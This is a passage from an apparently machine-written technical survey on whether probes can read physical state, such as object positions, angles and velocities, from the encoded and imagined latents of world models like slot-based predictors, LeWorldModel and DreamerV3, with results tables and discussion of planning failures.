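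Later predictors refine this design. *Object-Centric Video Prediction via Decoupling of Object Dynamics and Interactions* (2023) separates attention to an object's own past from attention between objects. *Slot-MPC* (2026) adds actions, so a planner can compare the futures that different actions lead to.

C-JEPA, which Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues introduced in *Causal-JEPA* (2026), must also fill in missing parts of the past. Training hides some objects' slots in every input frame except the earliest, which identifies the missing object. The predictor must infer the hidden slots from the other objects. On CLEVRER, a set of simulated collision videos with questions, hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With SAVi as the encoder, hiding two slots worked best, and hiding four reduced accuracy from 41.1% to 34.1%.

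Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, object that this masking changes the predictor's input, not what happens in the world. In their synthetic test, four objects and three irrelevant variables each had a slot, and the irrelevant variables changed along with the actions. A model trained to route each action into a single slot used an irrelevant variable's slot in every test case, so having a slot for each object doesn't guarantee that the predictor applies an action to the right one. They then ran pairs of simulations that differed only in the action and trained the model on which slot responded first. With this training, the model routed the action to the right object in 99.95% of cases.

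*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates what an object is from where it is. Its slots stay fixed within a planning context, and its predictor outputs masks that show where each slot's content will appear. An overseer could then take the centre of a predicted mask as the object's position, without a probe. But a slot may cover several objects, part of one, or the background, so the mask's centre may not be the centre of an object.

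### Matching slots to objects

Since all slots have the same format, one probe can read them all. But the training labels belong to objects, so researchers first have to match slots to objects. They usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total mismatch.

Suppose a cup stands 20 cm along a shelf and a knife 80 cm along it. The probe reads 23 from slot A and 78 from slot B, which gives these squared errors:

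| | Cup (20) | Knife (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Slot A (23) | 9 | 3,249 |
| Slot B (78) | 3,364 | 4 |

Matching A with the cup and B with the knife costs 13, and the reverse costs 6,613, so the algorithm picks the first.

Now suppose neither object moves, but after ten predicted steps the probe reads 79 from slot A and 21 from slot B. Matching the slots to the objects again gives a total squared error of only 2, while keeping the original match gives $59^2 + 59^2 = 6{,}962$. The fair score depends on what else the slots contain. If slot A now also has the knife's colour and shape, the two slots have simply exchanged objects and the prediction is fine. If slot A still has the cup's colour and shape, the model has put the cup where the knife should be. A position probe can't distinguish these cases, so the evaluation also needs an identity probe.

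An overseer checking a plan has no true future positions to match slots against, so they have to keep the match from the last observed frame or rely on the identity readings. Benchmarks for recorded video can detect swaps more easily. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026), for example, computes ARI over whole videos, which penalises slots that change objects between frames.

Matching by error can also flatter a probe. Take two objects at random positions between 0 and 1, and a probe with a separate output for each. It could answer $1/3$ and $2/3$ every time without using the latent at all. The matching assigns the lower answer to the lower object, so the mean squared error is $1/18$. The variance of a position is $1/12$, and so

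$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1/18}{1/12} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues guard against this in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning* (2021) by applying the same matching to their constant-answer baseline. They also try matching slots to objects by their masks, which doesn't depend on the probe's answers.

Matching can't repair badly formed slots. If one slot covers both the cup and the knife, a probe trained on squared error might predict 50, where there is no object. If the cup is split between two slots, the match uses only one of them. Wu and colleagues describe a third failure, in which SAVi had two nearly identical empty slots. When a new object entered the scene, both slots attended to it, so the next object to arrive had no free slot. SAVi didn't represent that object until another one left, and until then a probe would have had no slot to read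 it from. Adding randomness to the slots solved the problem.

### What per-object probes recover

Dittadi and colleagues compared four kinds of slot model with ordinary VAEs on five sets of synthetic images. In most cases, their probes accurately predicted properties such as position, colour, size and shape from the slots. The VAE scores were generally lower, though not always by much, and larger probes often didn't raise them significantly. Dittadi and colleagues conclude that the VAE latents contain the information in a less accessible form, but they also say the two types of latent are difficult to compare. The images are static, so the study doesn't cover velocity or mass.

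The clearest advantage of slots was that errors stayed local. When one object had an unfamiliar colour, texture or shape, readings of the other objects hardly changed. Readings of the altered object often became much worse, and refitting the probe didn't help significantly, which suggests that the encoder had represented the object badly. Slot models with a higher ARI had better probe scores on every dataset.

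*Causal Process Models* (2025) divides each object's latent into eight parts, four of them meant for properties that can change. In a setting with three objects, linear probes read location from those four with an R² of about 0.99, and from the other four with an R² of 0.08 to 0.14. An overseer can tell from this model's structure which vector belongs to an object and which part of that vector to read.

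In a simple scene, a single unstructured vector can be just as readable as slots. *LeWorldModel* (2026) probes PLDM, a planner that uses one such vector, for the position of the cube in OGBench-Cube, and reports correlations of 0.985 with a linear probe and 0.999 with an MLP. Slots can add little when there is only one object to find, but they should be more useful when a scene contains several similar objects, because a probe on a single vector then has no natural order for its outputs.

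### Contact predictions from imagined slots

Bear, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Physion*, test whether predicted latents help to answer a question about the future. They simulated eight kinds of scene, such as falling towers and rolling objects, in which a red object and a yellow one may or may not touch. The model sees the first 1.5 seconds. A logistic regression then predicts contact from one of three inputs:

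| Input to the probe | Encoded latents | Imagined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | First 1.5 seconds | None |
| Observed + simulated | First 1.5 seconds | The model's rollout |
| Full | Whole video | None |

Bear and colleagues fitted a new probe for each input. For the image-based models, adding the rollout made no difference overall (p = 0.53), but encoding the whole video raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The probes could therefore detect contact to some extent when the encoder's input included it, but the rollouts didn't help them predict it.

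The model computes its rollout from the observed latents, so the rollout can't contain any information about the outcome that those latents lack. It can only put the information already in them into a form that a simple probe can use. Any gain from adding the rollout to the probe's input therefore shows how much useful computation the predictor has done.

According to the paper's summary, object-centric models generally did better than other vision models. This is true of some of the models trained only on Physion's videos. But encoders pretrained to classify photographs, which have no slots, did better than the best of those models.

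SlotFormer did gain from its rollouts. Wu and colleagues used a probe that scores every pair of slots and takes the maximum over all pairs and time steps, so slot order doesn't affect the result and no matching is needed. The probe was right 65.2% of the time with observed slots and 67.1% with predicted slots added, compared with 71% for people in Bear and colleagues' experiment. The gain is small, about 23 of the benchmark's 1,200 test videos. It shrank to 0.2 points when the predictor was trained on encoded slots instead of its own predictions, which fits the idea that training on rollouts makes them more useful.

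Fitting the probe to all 150 frames of each video led to severe overfitting, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate over the rollout and leave artefacts in the later predictions. They therefore fitted it only to the first 75 frames, of which the model observes 45 and predicts 30. Since this probe trained partly on imagined slots, its accuracy doesn't show whether a probe fitted only on encoded slots would transfer to imagined ones.

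SlotFormer's image decoder comes closer to a transfer test because it was trained on encoded slots and then frozen while the predictor learned. However, on some datasets the predictor's loss included errors in the decoded images, so the predictor learned to produce slots that this decoder could decode. In CLEVRER, the decoded masks of predicted objects still overlapped the true ones by only 29.8% on average over 42 steps. A rival model had an overlap of 18.3% but a slightly higher ARI for foreground objects, because that version of ARI doesn't penalise background pixels wrongly assigned to an object.

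Despite the low overlap, the predicted slots held useful information about collisions. When Wu and colleagues gave the slots to a question-answering network, its accuracy on questions about future events rose from 87.3% to 93.3%.

### When an object is hidden

An object hidden behind a screen provides no image features for its slot. The update in slot attention is a weighted average of image features, so its size doesn't depend on how much attention the slot gets. Suppose the slot gets 0.1% of the attention from each of ten regions showing the screen, and practically none from elsewhere. After normalisation, each of those regions has a weight of 10%, and the slot gets a full-sized update made of screen features. The GRU could learn to ignore such updates, but the average doesn't indicate how small the original shares were.

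Loci-Looped, the model in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023), has gates that control how much each slot relies on the image versus the model's own prediction. The gates learned to close during occlusion, when 99.2% of the slots' input came from prediction. Of the slots that had found an object before it was hidden, 96.6% had a position error below 10% when the object left the scene. Versions of the model without this adaptive loop tracked hidden objects poorly.

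The paper also reports that the imagined paths were accurate during the occlusion itself, when the slot is in effect an imagined latent. The final error alone could not establish this, because a slot could stop tracking its object behind the screen and resume afterwards. Loci-Looped represents position explicitly, so researchers can read it the same way whether the object is visible or hidden.

ADEPT and PLATO, two other models with built-in permanence, get more help finding or tracking objects. ADEPT, from 2019, converts images into explicit object descriptions and tracks them with a physics engine, which can keep simulating an object behind a screen. PLATO, from 2022, receives masks that mark the objects and keeps a separate memory for each one. Surprise scores rise in both models when a hidden object fails to reappear. These results show that separate object states can support permanence,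 but not that a model can discover the objects by itself in ordinary video.

### Natural video and models without slots

Finding objects is much harder in real footage. On YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos, *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) reports a foreground ARI of 36.3 for SlotContrast, a slot model from 2025. Replacing its learned predictor with a copy of the previous slots gave 36.6. Evidently, a slot can follow an object through recorded frames even if the model doesn't predict where the object will go, so good tracking is weak evidence that a model will produce good rollouts.

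Planners can also work well with slots that would be hard to read. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) shows that VideoSAUR, the encoder C-JEPA uses, spreads objects over several slots and mixes them with the background. C-JEPA still solved 85.3% of PushT tasks with these slots, while a simpler model with SlotContrast's cleaner slots solved 84.7%. Without masking and information about the robot's own state, however, the success rate with VideoSAUR's slots fell to 74.7%.

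Across SlotContrast checkpoints, planning success on PushT correlated with foreground ARI at 0.96. Better slots probably explain part of this, though later checkpoints may also have improved in other ways. On OGBench-Cube, the relation levelled off early. The large robot arm dominates the ARI score there and the small cube hardly affects it, so a high ARI doesn't guarantee a good slot for the cube, which is the object that matters.

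A planner may not need slots. In Nam and colleagues' comparison, DINO-WM, which predicts features for every image patch, solved 91.3% of PushT tasks, while the slot-based C-JEPA solved 88.7%. However, C-JEPA's input was about 1% the size of DINO-WM's, and it planned more than eight times faster. When Nazirjonov and colleagues changed colours and sizes, DINO-WM was nearly as robust as the slot model they tested, while LeWorldModel did much worse. The two robust models both use pretrained image features, which probably matter more for robustness here than the slots do.

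Large vision models without slots also group patches into objects. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that probes can reliably detect whether two patches belong to the same object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that this signal weakens as the patches get farther apart, even for objects of equal size, although it never disappears. A probe might link neighbouring parts of a long table but fail to link its two ends. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) notes that video models can also encode motion direction across many units.

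For observed images, an overseer can use a separate segmentation model. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu et al., 2025) cuts objects out of the image and encodes each one separately, which clearly outperformed slot methods at classifying objects against misleading backgrounds. But this needs an image, and a latent planner predicts futures without producing any. Predicted slots keep objects apart in those futures, as long as each slot stays with its object. If a slot doesn't, the overseer can't use its number to find the object, because slot numbers don't correspond to places in the scene, as *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out.

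## LeWorldModel and related planners: physical state in compact latents

LeWorldModel, released in March 2026, summarises a whole scene in one vector of 192 numbers. The vector has no separate slots for each object, so locating a block requires fitting a probe. *LeWorldModel* reports such probes for three simulated tasks, and later papers ran similar probes on modified versions of the model. Together, the results show how changes in training affect what a probe can read.

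### Training and planning

The encoder is a small vision transformer that turns a single video frame into a latent $z_t$. The predictor takes recent latents (three for PushT and OGBench-Cube, one for TwoRoom) and a block of five actions, and outputs the latent expected five environment steps later. Both networks train together on recorded episodes, without rewards, to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z).$$

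The second term prevents collapse. SIGReg projects a batch of latents $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions, which gives a list of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_N$ for each direction. It then measures how far each list is from a standard bell curve:

$$T = \int w(u)\, \Big| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} e^{iuh_n} - e^{-u^2/2} \Big|^2 du .$$

The two terms inside the bars are the Fourier transforms of the list and of the bell curve, $w$ is a weighting function, and SIGReg is the average of $T$ over all directions. If the encoder gave every frame the same latent, each list would repeat a single value and $T$ would be large. Latents that match the bell curve in every direction must follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all 192 coordinates. SIGReg therefore forces the latents to vary, but it doesn't determine which properties of the scene they vary with.

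To plan, the model encodes an image of the goal as $z_g$ and searches for actions whose rollout ends near $z_g$. It samples 300 sequences of five action blocks, scores each by $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$, where $\hat z_H$ is the last predicted latent, and samples again around the best 30. After 10 to 30 rounds, it carries out the plan, which covers 25 environment steps, and then plans again.

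*LeWorldModel* compares its model with two other planners, PLDM and DINO-WM. Like LeWorldModel, PLDM trains its encoder from scratch, but its loss has seven terms. Some keep the latents varied and uncorrelated, one makes them change smoothly over time, and one requires the model to infer the action from two consecutive latents, though tuning set the weight of this action term to zero in this comparison. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder, the image model DINOv2, pretrained on about 124 million images, and learns to predict its features. DINOv2 outputs a vector for every image patch, so DINO-WM's latent has about 200 times as many vectors as LeWorldModel's, and planning with it takes up to 48 times as long.

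None of LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM plans best on every task. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, list success rates on PushT of 96% for LeWorldModel, 78% for PLDM and 74% for DINO-WM. On OGBench-Cube, DINO-WM leads with 86%, against 74% for LeWorldModel and 65% for PLDM. On TwoRoom, the simplest task, LeWorldModel ranks last with 87%, against 97% for PLDM and 100% for DINO-WM.

### What the probes recover

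The protocol is simple. With the encoder frozen, a linear probe and an MLP probe each predict a physical variable from the encoded latent. The table gives the mean squared error of each probe, with the Pearson correlation in brackets:

| Variable | DINO-WM, linear | PLDM, linear | LeWorldModel, linear | DINO-WM, MLP | PLDM, MLP | LeWorldModel, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | | | | | | |
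| Agent position | 0.488 (0.824) | 0.008 (0.996) | 0.008 (0.996) | 0.000 (0.999) | 0.000 (1.000) | 0.000 (1.000) |
| **PushT** | | | | | | |
| Agent position | 1.888 (0.977) | 0.090 (0.955) | 0.052 (0.974) | 0.003 (0.999) | 0.014 (0.993) | 0.004 (0.998) |
| Block position | 0.006 (0.997) | 0.122 (0.938) | 0.029 (0.986) | 0.002 (0.999) | 0.011 (0.994) | 0.001 (0.999) |
| Block angle | 0.050 (0.979) | 0.446 (0.745) | 0.187 (0.902) | 0.009 (0.995) | 0.056 (0.972) | 0.021 (0.990) |
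| **OGBench-Cube** | | | | | | |
| Cube position | 0.085 (0.991) | 0.031 (0.985) | 0.007 (0.997) | 0.007 (0.998) | 0.003 (0.999) | 0.002 (0.999) |
| Gripper position | 0.024 (0.996) | 0.052 (0.974) | 0.018 (0.991) | 0.004 (0.999) | 0.013 (0.993) | 0.003 (0.998) |
| Gripper state | 0.114 (0.943) | 0.234 (0.876) | 0.121 (0.938) | 0.038 (0.982) | 0.066 (0.967) | 0.048 (0.976) |
| Gripper yaw | 3.317 (0.828) | 0.996 (0.056) | 0.980 (0.124) | 0.167 (0.917) | 0.985 (0.117) | 0.952 (0.213) |
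| Joint position | 0.960 (0.808) | 0.372 (0.695) | 0.352 (0.706) | 0.200 (0.870) | 0.340 (0.728) | 0.330 (0.742) |
| Joint velocity | 0.792 (0.763) | 1.016 (0.115) | 1.021 (0.095) | 0.263 (0.852) | 0.661 (0.536) | 0.818 (0.386) |
| Cube yaw | 4.223 (0.176) | 0.996 (0.061) | 0.996 (0.062) | 0.916 (0.304) | 0.989 (0.106) | 0.973 (0.164) |
| Cube orientation (quaternion) | 1.596 (0.257) | 1.021 (0.066) | 1.019 (0.087) | 0.769 (0.411) | 0.989 (0.218) | 0.963 (0.224) |

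The errors appear to be in units of each variable's variance, so guessing the mean would give an error of about 1. If so, a well-calibrated probe should have an error of $1 - r^2$. For the agent's position in PushT, LeWorldModel's correlation of 0.974 implies an error of 0.051, and the reported error is 0.052. DINO-WM's linear probe has a slightly higher correlation, 0.977, but an error of 1.888, which corresponds to an R² of about −0.9. Its readings must have the wrong offset or scale, which doesn't affect the correlation.

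Positions are easy to read from all three models, at least with an MLP. In simple scenes, a linear probe can often read them from raw pixels, so a random encoder might also do well. The paper reports no such control.

Angles are harder for a linear probe because they wrap around, so 359° and 1° look almost the same but are far apart as labels. An MLP can correct for this, and on PushT it reads the block's angle well from every model. On OGBench-Cube, the MLP reads the gripper's yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis) from DINO-WM with a correlation of 0.917 but from LeWorldModel with only 0.213. The yaw is evidently visible in the image, but LeWorldModel's encoder can satisfy both of its loss terms without encoding it. DINO-WM uses DINOv2 features, which were learned from far more varied images and stay frozen, so training on the robot task can't remove detail from them. *LeWorldModel*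 attributes DINO-WM's advantage to this pretraining. DINO-WM's much larger latent may also contribute, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

No model does well on the cube's own rotation. One reason could be that a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn.

The velocity result needs a different explanation, because a single frame doesn't show how fast an arm is moving. The recordings come from a scripted controller that picks up the cube and puts it down, so the arm's pose partly determines its next movement. DINO-WM's latents give a better reading of the joint positions, which would also allow a better guess at their velocities. That guess could fail if the arm moves unusually, which is when an overseer needs it.

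The results of a surprise test are consistent with the good position scores. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose significantly in all three environments when an object teleported mid-episode. A sudden colour change had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

### Which training changes move which variable

Three follow-ups each changed a different part of the training and ran these probes on PushT. Gao and Xu changed the predictor to output the latents for one to five action blocks ahead directly from the encoded latent, instead of feeding its own outputs back in. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) changed the regulariser to apply the Gaussian test separately in 16 random 12-dimensional subspaces, which constrains the whole latent less tightly. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed SIGReg and instead trained a small network to recover the actions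 from the difference between two latents. If the latents collapsed, every difference would be zero and the network could not recover the actions.

These are the errors of the linear probes:

| Variable in PushT | LeWorldModel, original | Fast-LeWM | Sub-JEPA | LeWorldModel, retrained | Delta-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent position | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Block position | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.189 |
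| Block angle | 0.187 | 0.314 | 0.218 | 0.004 | 0.011 |

The last two columns come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained every model for 50 epochs instead of 10 and fitted their own probes. LeWorldModel's error for the block's angle fell from 0.187 to 0.004, a bigger change than any of the new designs produced. Longer training or a different way of encoding the angle as a label could explain this drop. On OGBench-Cube, however, LeWorldModel's error for the cube's position rose from 0.007 to 0.464. Only models from the same study can therefore be compared safely.

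Positions are about as easy to read from Fast-LeWM and Sub-JEPA as from the original LeWorldModel, but the angle is harder to read linearly. The latents still encode the angle, in a less linear form: with an MLP probe, the angle error is 0.009 for Fast-LeWM and 0.021 for Sub-JEPA, against 0.021 for the original. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dividing the latent into subspaces breaks up the structure of the angle. That can't explain the result for Fast-LeWM, which keeps the original regulariser and has a larger linear-probe error than Sub-JEPA.

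Delta-JEPA makes the agent easier to read from the latents but makes the block harder to read. This fits its training signal, because an action always moves the agent but moves the block only on contact. On OGBench-Cube, where the gripper carries the cube, both became easier to read. The error fell from 0.515 to 0.007 for the gripper's position and from 0.464 to 0.038 for the cube's.

Zhang and colleagues also tested motion more fairly by reading the change in position from the difference between two consecutive latents. In TwoRoom, the linear error for the agent's movement was 0.444 with LeWorldModel and 0.016 with Delta-JEPA. In PushT, Delta-JEPA again had a lower error for the agent (0.018 against 0.091) but a higher error for the block (0.189 against 0.073).

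A more direct way to make a variable readable is to train on its true values. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, added five losses to LeWorldModel. One trains a small network to predict physical variables from both encoded and imagined latents. On OGBench-Cube there are 28 of these variables, including the arm's joints, the gripper and the cube's pose. A ridge probe fitted afterwards gave these R² values:

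| What the probe reads | LeWorldModel | PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|
| Full state, all probe training data | 0.744 | 0.874 |
| Full state, 1% of the data | 0.268 | 0.610 |
| Gripper pose | 0.654 | 0.982 |
| Cube pose | 0.779 | 0.789 |

At 1%, the probe had at most 84 examples for 192 coordinates. With so few examples, ridge regression mainly recovers variables that cause large differences between latents, so PhyLatent's losses probably made differences in physical state change the latents more. This could help an overseer who has few labelled examples.

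Nearly all of the improvement came from the gripper. The cube's pose was also among the training labels, but its score hardly changed. The cube's quarter-turn symmetry might explain this, but an MLP probe on a PLDM that Zhang and colleagues retrained reached a correlation of 0.904 for the cube's yaw, so the images must contain some information about it. Zeng and colleagues warn that the probe is not independent evidence, because the model trained on related labels. A high score partly confirms that this training worked, and gives little information about variables that were not among the labels.

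Without such labels, the encoder may ignore an object. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* trained LeWorldModel on a scene in which a white ball bounces around on its own and the agent has to move a red ball to a target. Distances between latents had a rank correlation of 0.423 with distances between the white ball's positions, but −0.010 with distances between the red ball's positions. Only 1.1% of plans succeeded. An encoder that tracks only the white ball can still produce varied and predictable latents, which is all that LeWorldModel's loss requires. The researchers then trained an extra network to predict features of both balls' bounding boxes from the latent. The red ball's correlation rose to 0.431 and planning success to 92.4%, while the white ball's correlation fell to 0.325.

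The paper concludes that the original latents did not represent the red ball. The very low planning success makes this plausible, but the correlations alone don't establish it, because a variable can be easy to decode and still have little effect on distances. On OGBench-Cube, LeWorldModel's correlation on the same measure was 0.020, yet 66.4% of its plans succeeded.

### Decodable state that the planner does not use

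Good probe scores don't guarantee good plans. On Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, Zhang and colleagues read the fingertip's position from PLDM with a linear correlation of 0.992 and from Delta-JEPA with only 0.777. Yet Delta-JEPA solved 81% of the tasks and PLDM only 64%. The four LeWorldModel variants described at the start show the same mismatch between probe scores and planning success.

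*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) offers an explanation based on LeWorldModel in TwoRoom. The main checkpoint, from an independent reproduction, reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. To test whether the predictor was losing accuracy in long rollouts, Singh rolled the model forward on recorded actions and divided its latent error by the error of a static baseline, which assumes that nothing moves. The ratio rose slowly, from 0.066 after one planner step (five environment steps) to 0.090 after five planner steps, 0.152 after ten and 0.189 after fifteen.

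The planner looks only five planner steps ahead, and at that range the predictor's error is still less than a tenth of the baseline's. This doesn't completely rule out the predictor as a source of the problem, because the planner also scores action sequences unlike any in the recordings, and the predictor may do worse on those.

A ridge probe on the same encoded latents also predicted the position accurately, with an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 1.7 units in an arena where some positions are more than 150 units apart.

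The distance between latents was much less informative. It averaged 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, rose to about 20 at 60 to 80 units, and then stayed between 19.9 and 20.7, falling slightly beyond 120 units. Each distant goal is a state from 100 steps later in a recording. Even an efficient route to one typically takes 24 to 49 steps, which is often too long for a 25-step plan, so the planner has to compare plans that only get partway there. At that range, the planner's cost hardly changes as the agent gets closer to the goal, and it can fall as the agent moves away. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

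Singh doesn't explain why the distance levels off, but the regulariser is a likely cause. If two latents are independent draws from the Gaussian that SIGReg aims for, then

$$\mathbb E\, \lVert z - z' \rVert^2 = 2 \times 192 = 384, \qquad \sqrt{384} \approx 19.6,$$

which is close to the observed plateau. The state of TwoRoom is little more than a point on a flat map. To spread such a simple state over 192 dimensions, the encoder would have to fold the map so tightly that any two distant points end up about equally far apart. A linear probe can still find the few directions that follow position, while the planner's cost adds up all 192. The results of Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. Their looser regulariser improved planning most in TwoRoom, from 84% to 95%, and the latents there occupied fewer dimensions.

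Singh then replaced only the planner's cost function. Using the distance between positions read by the ridge probe raised success on the distant goals from 26% to 88%. Using a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two frames instead raised it to 98%. The network's estimates correlated less strongly with straight-line distance than the probe's did (0.82 against 0.99), but they reflected the wall between the rooms. At equal straight-line distance, the cost was 24% higher for pairs on opposite sides of the wall.

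Both new costs were fitted on encoded latents and then applied to imagined ones, so they depend on how well such readings transfer. With the original authors' weights, whose predictor is less accurate, the step-counting network's error was 74% higher on imagined latents. Even after further training on imagined latents, it reached only 34% of distant goals, while the ridge probe reached 70% and the original cost 14%. (The next section covers direct transfer tests on LeWorldModel's rollouts.)

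The study tested four checkpoints in one very simple environment, with one training run per checkpoint and 50 episodes per condition. Success on distant goals rose with the quality of the distance measure, but the checkpoints also differed in history length, action format and pixel normalisation.

Zeng and colleagues traced some failed LeWorldModel plans on OGBench-Cube to the distance measure and others to the predictor. They replayed the failed plans alongside alternatives that the planner had considered. In one case, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from the goal, while an alternative would have left it 1.5 cm away. When they encoded the real outcomes, the worse one had the lower cost (207 against 345), so the planner would have ranked the two plans wrongly even with a perfect predictor. In another case, the encoded outcomes were ranked correctly (227 for the failed plan, 81 for the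 better one), but the costs computed from the predicted latents were 3 and 55. A cost based on the cube's decoded position might have corrected the first decision, but probably not the second, because the predicted latent of the failed plan almost matched the goal, and a probe would have placed the cube there too.

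## Probes applied to imagined rollouts in control tasks

The LeWorldModel scores in the last section come from encoded latents, but the model's planner chooses actions using imagined ones. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared the two kinds of latent in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. They used three simulated tasks simple enough that a good world model should master them. In Pendulum a motor swings a pole upright, in CartPole a moving cart swings the pole upright, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Three to six numbers describe the full state of each task.

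Each model has one version trained on rendered images and another trained on the simulator's true state, with four training runs per version and task. The state version receives positions and velocities directly, so the gap between the two versions shows how much harder it is to learn the dynamics from images.

### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Predicting one step from an encoded latent must give the same result as letting the environment take that step and encoding what follows, and no two states may share a latent. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model meets the first condition. In each of 1,000 test episodes $e$, the model encodes the start and rolls forward $H$ steps using the recorded actions. LRC compares the imagined latent $\hat z_{e,H}$ with the encoded latent $z_{e,H}$ of the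 same moment. The paper computes an R² for each latent coordinate and averages them, weighted by each coordinate's variance, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded latent at step $H$. A score of 100% means that the latents match exactly. Always predicting the average would score 0, and scores can be negative.

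LRC uses no probe, so probe errors can't lower it. But high-variance coordinates dominate the score. If a velocity accounts for 1% of the latent's variance, a model that always predicts the average velocity but predicts everything else perfectly still has an LRC of 99%.

The next table gives the ten-step LRC on CartPole and the error of probes that read velocity from encoded latents. The error is a percentage of the error of a control probe fitted on shuffled labels. In the last column of each group, the model received the true velocities along with the images.

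| Model | LRC, states | LRC, images | LRC, images + velocity | Velocity error, states | Velocity error, images | Velocity error, images + velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 1.9 |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 0.7 | 10.2 | 1.3 |

Learning from images lowered the LRC of every model, and TD-MPC2's fell the most. The models rank differently by reward. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earn high rewards despite their inaccurate rollouts, perhaps because they can use the new observation at each step to correct their errors. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may also compensate for the predictor's errors. LeWorldModel has no such networks and depends on its rollouts. Its image version had the highest LRC of the three but earned a reward of only 151, compared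 with 757 for its state version.

The paper concludes that none of these models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That fits the image versions, but the state version of LeWorldModel looks like an exception, since it solved CartPole and still had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps.

### What the probes read, and what velocity adds

Across the three tasks, MLP probes on encoded latents predicted positions and angles with errors of 0–7% of the control's error in most conditions. Velocity errors were 3–22% of the control's, and were consistently higher for models trained on images. Even 22% is fairly accurate. Because the control can do little more than predict values near the mean, 22% corresponds to an R² of roughly $1 - 0.22^2 \approx 0.95$, if the two sets of errors have a similar distribution.

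A small velocity error matters more in a rollout than in a single reading because it causes a growing position error. If a cart's velocity is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, its position will be off by 3 centimetres after 0.3 seconds, even if the prediction is otherwise perfect. In CartPole, the velocity errors were also largest at high speeds, when an overseer would most want an accurate reading.

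Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then applied the frozen probes to CartPole rollouts as a transfer test. For all three image-trained models, the decoded pole angle diverged from the true angle within 30 steps, or less than a second of simulated time. The paper shows example rollouts but gives no average error for these readings. A decoded curve can't show whether the predictor or the probe went wrong, but the LRC scores help. After ten steps, TD-MPC2's imagined latents were far from the encoded ones, so the rollout itself had gone wrong, and the probe may also have been reading latents unlike any in its training data. LeWorldModel's imagined latents were still close to the encoded ones at that point, so its probes probably gave similar readings from both.

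To find out how much of the problem came from velocity, the researchers trained new image models that received the true velocities of the cart and pole with each observed frame. During a rollout, the predictor had to track velocity without this input. TD-MPC2 improved greatly and LeWorldModel slightly. The paper says the change had no effect on DreamerV3, but DreamerV3's ten-step LRC fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, and velocity was hardly easier to read from its latents. The paper mentions one possible reason, which is that the velocity reaches DreamerV3's posterior but not its prior.

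A further variant shows that a model can predict its own latents well while missing an important variable. When LeWorldModel received only one frame at a time, its velocity error rose to 130%, worse than the shuffled control, yet its ten-step LRC was 79.4%. TD-MPC2 with three frames showed the opposite pattern, with a velocity error of 11.5% and an LRC of 29.6%, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

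Planning can fail even when the model's input contains velocity information. In another experiment, LeWorldModel received the full CartPole state after it had passed through up to three fixed, invertible layers. These layers lose no information, but LRC and reward fell as their number increased, and the planner solved the task only with one layer or none. The probe's position error was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two, so probe scores alone would hardly have distinguished the model that supported successful planning from the one that didn't.

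### Perfect probes with a corrupted predictor

The probes also keep a perfect score in the paper's artificial planner, however bad the noisy predictor makes the rollouts. This follows from the design, because the noise never reaches the encoded latents. The paper simply sets the linear probe's score to 1, since the latent already is the state. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how often trained models have a bad predictor.

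A second version puts the noise in the encoder and leaves the predictor exact. LRC again collapses, although the probes still score well and the reward can stay high. Small errors in the starting latent grow as the rollout continues. For example, a 1° error in an angle that grows by 10% per step exceeds 17° after 30 steps. A low LRC can therefore come from a slightly inaccurate encoder, even when the predictor is perfect.

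### Random actions and random latents

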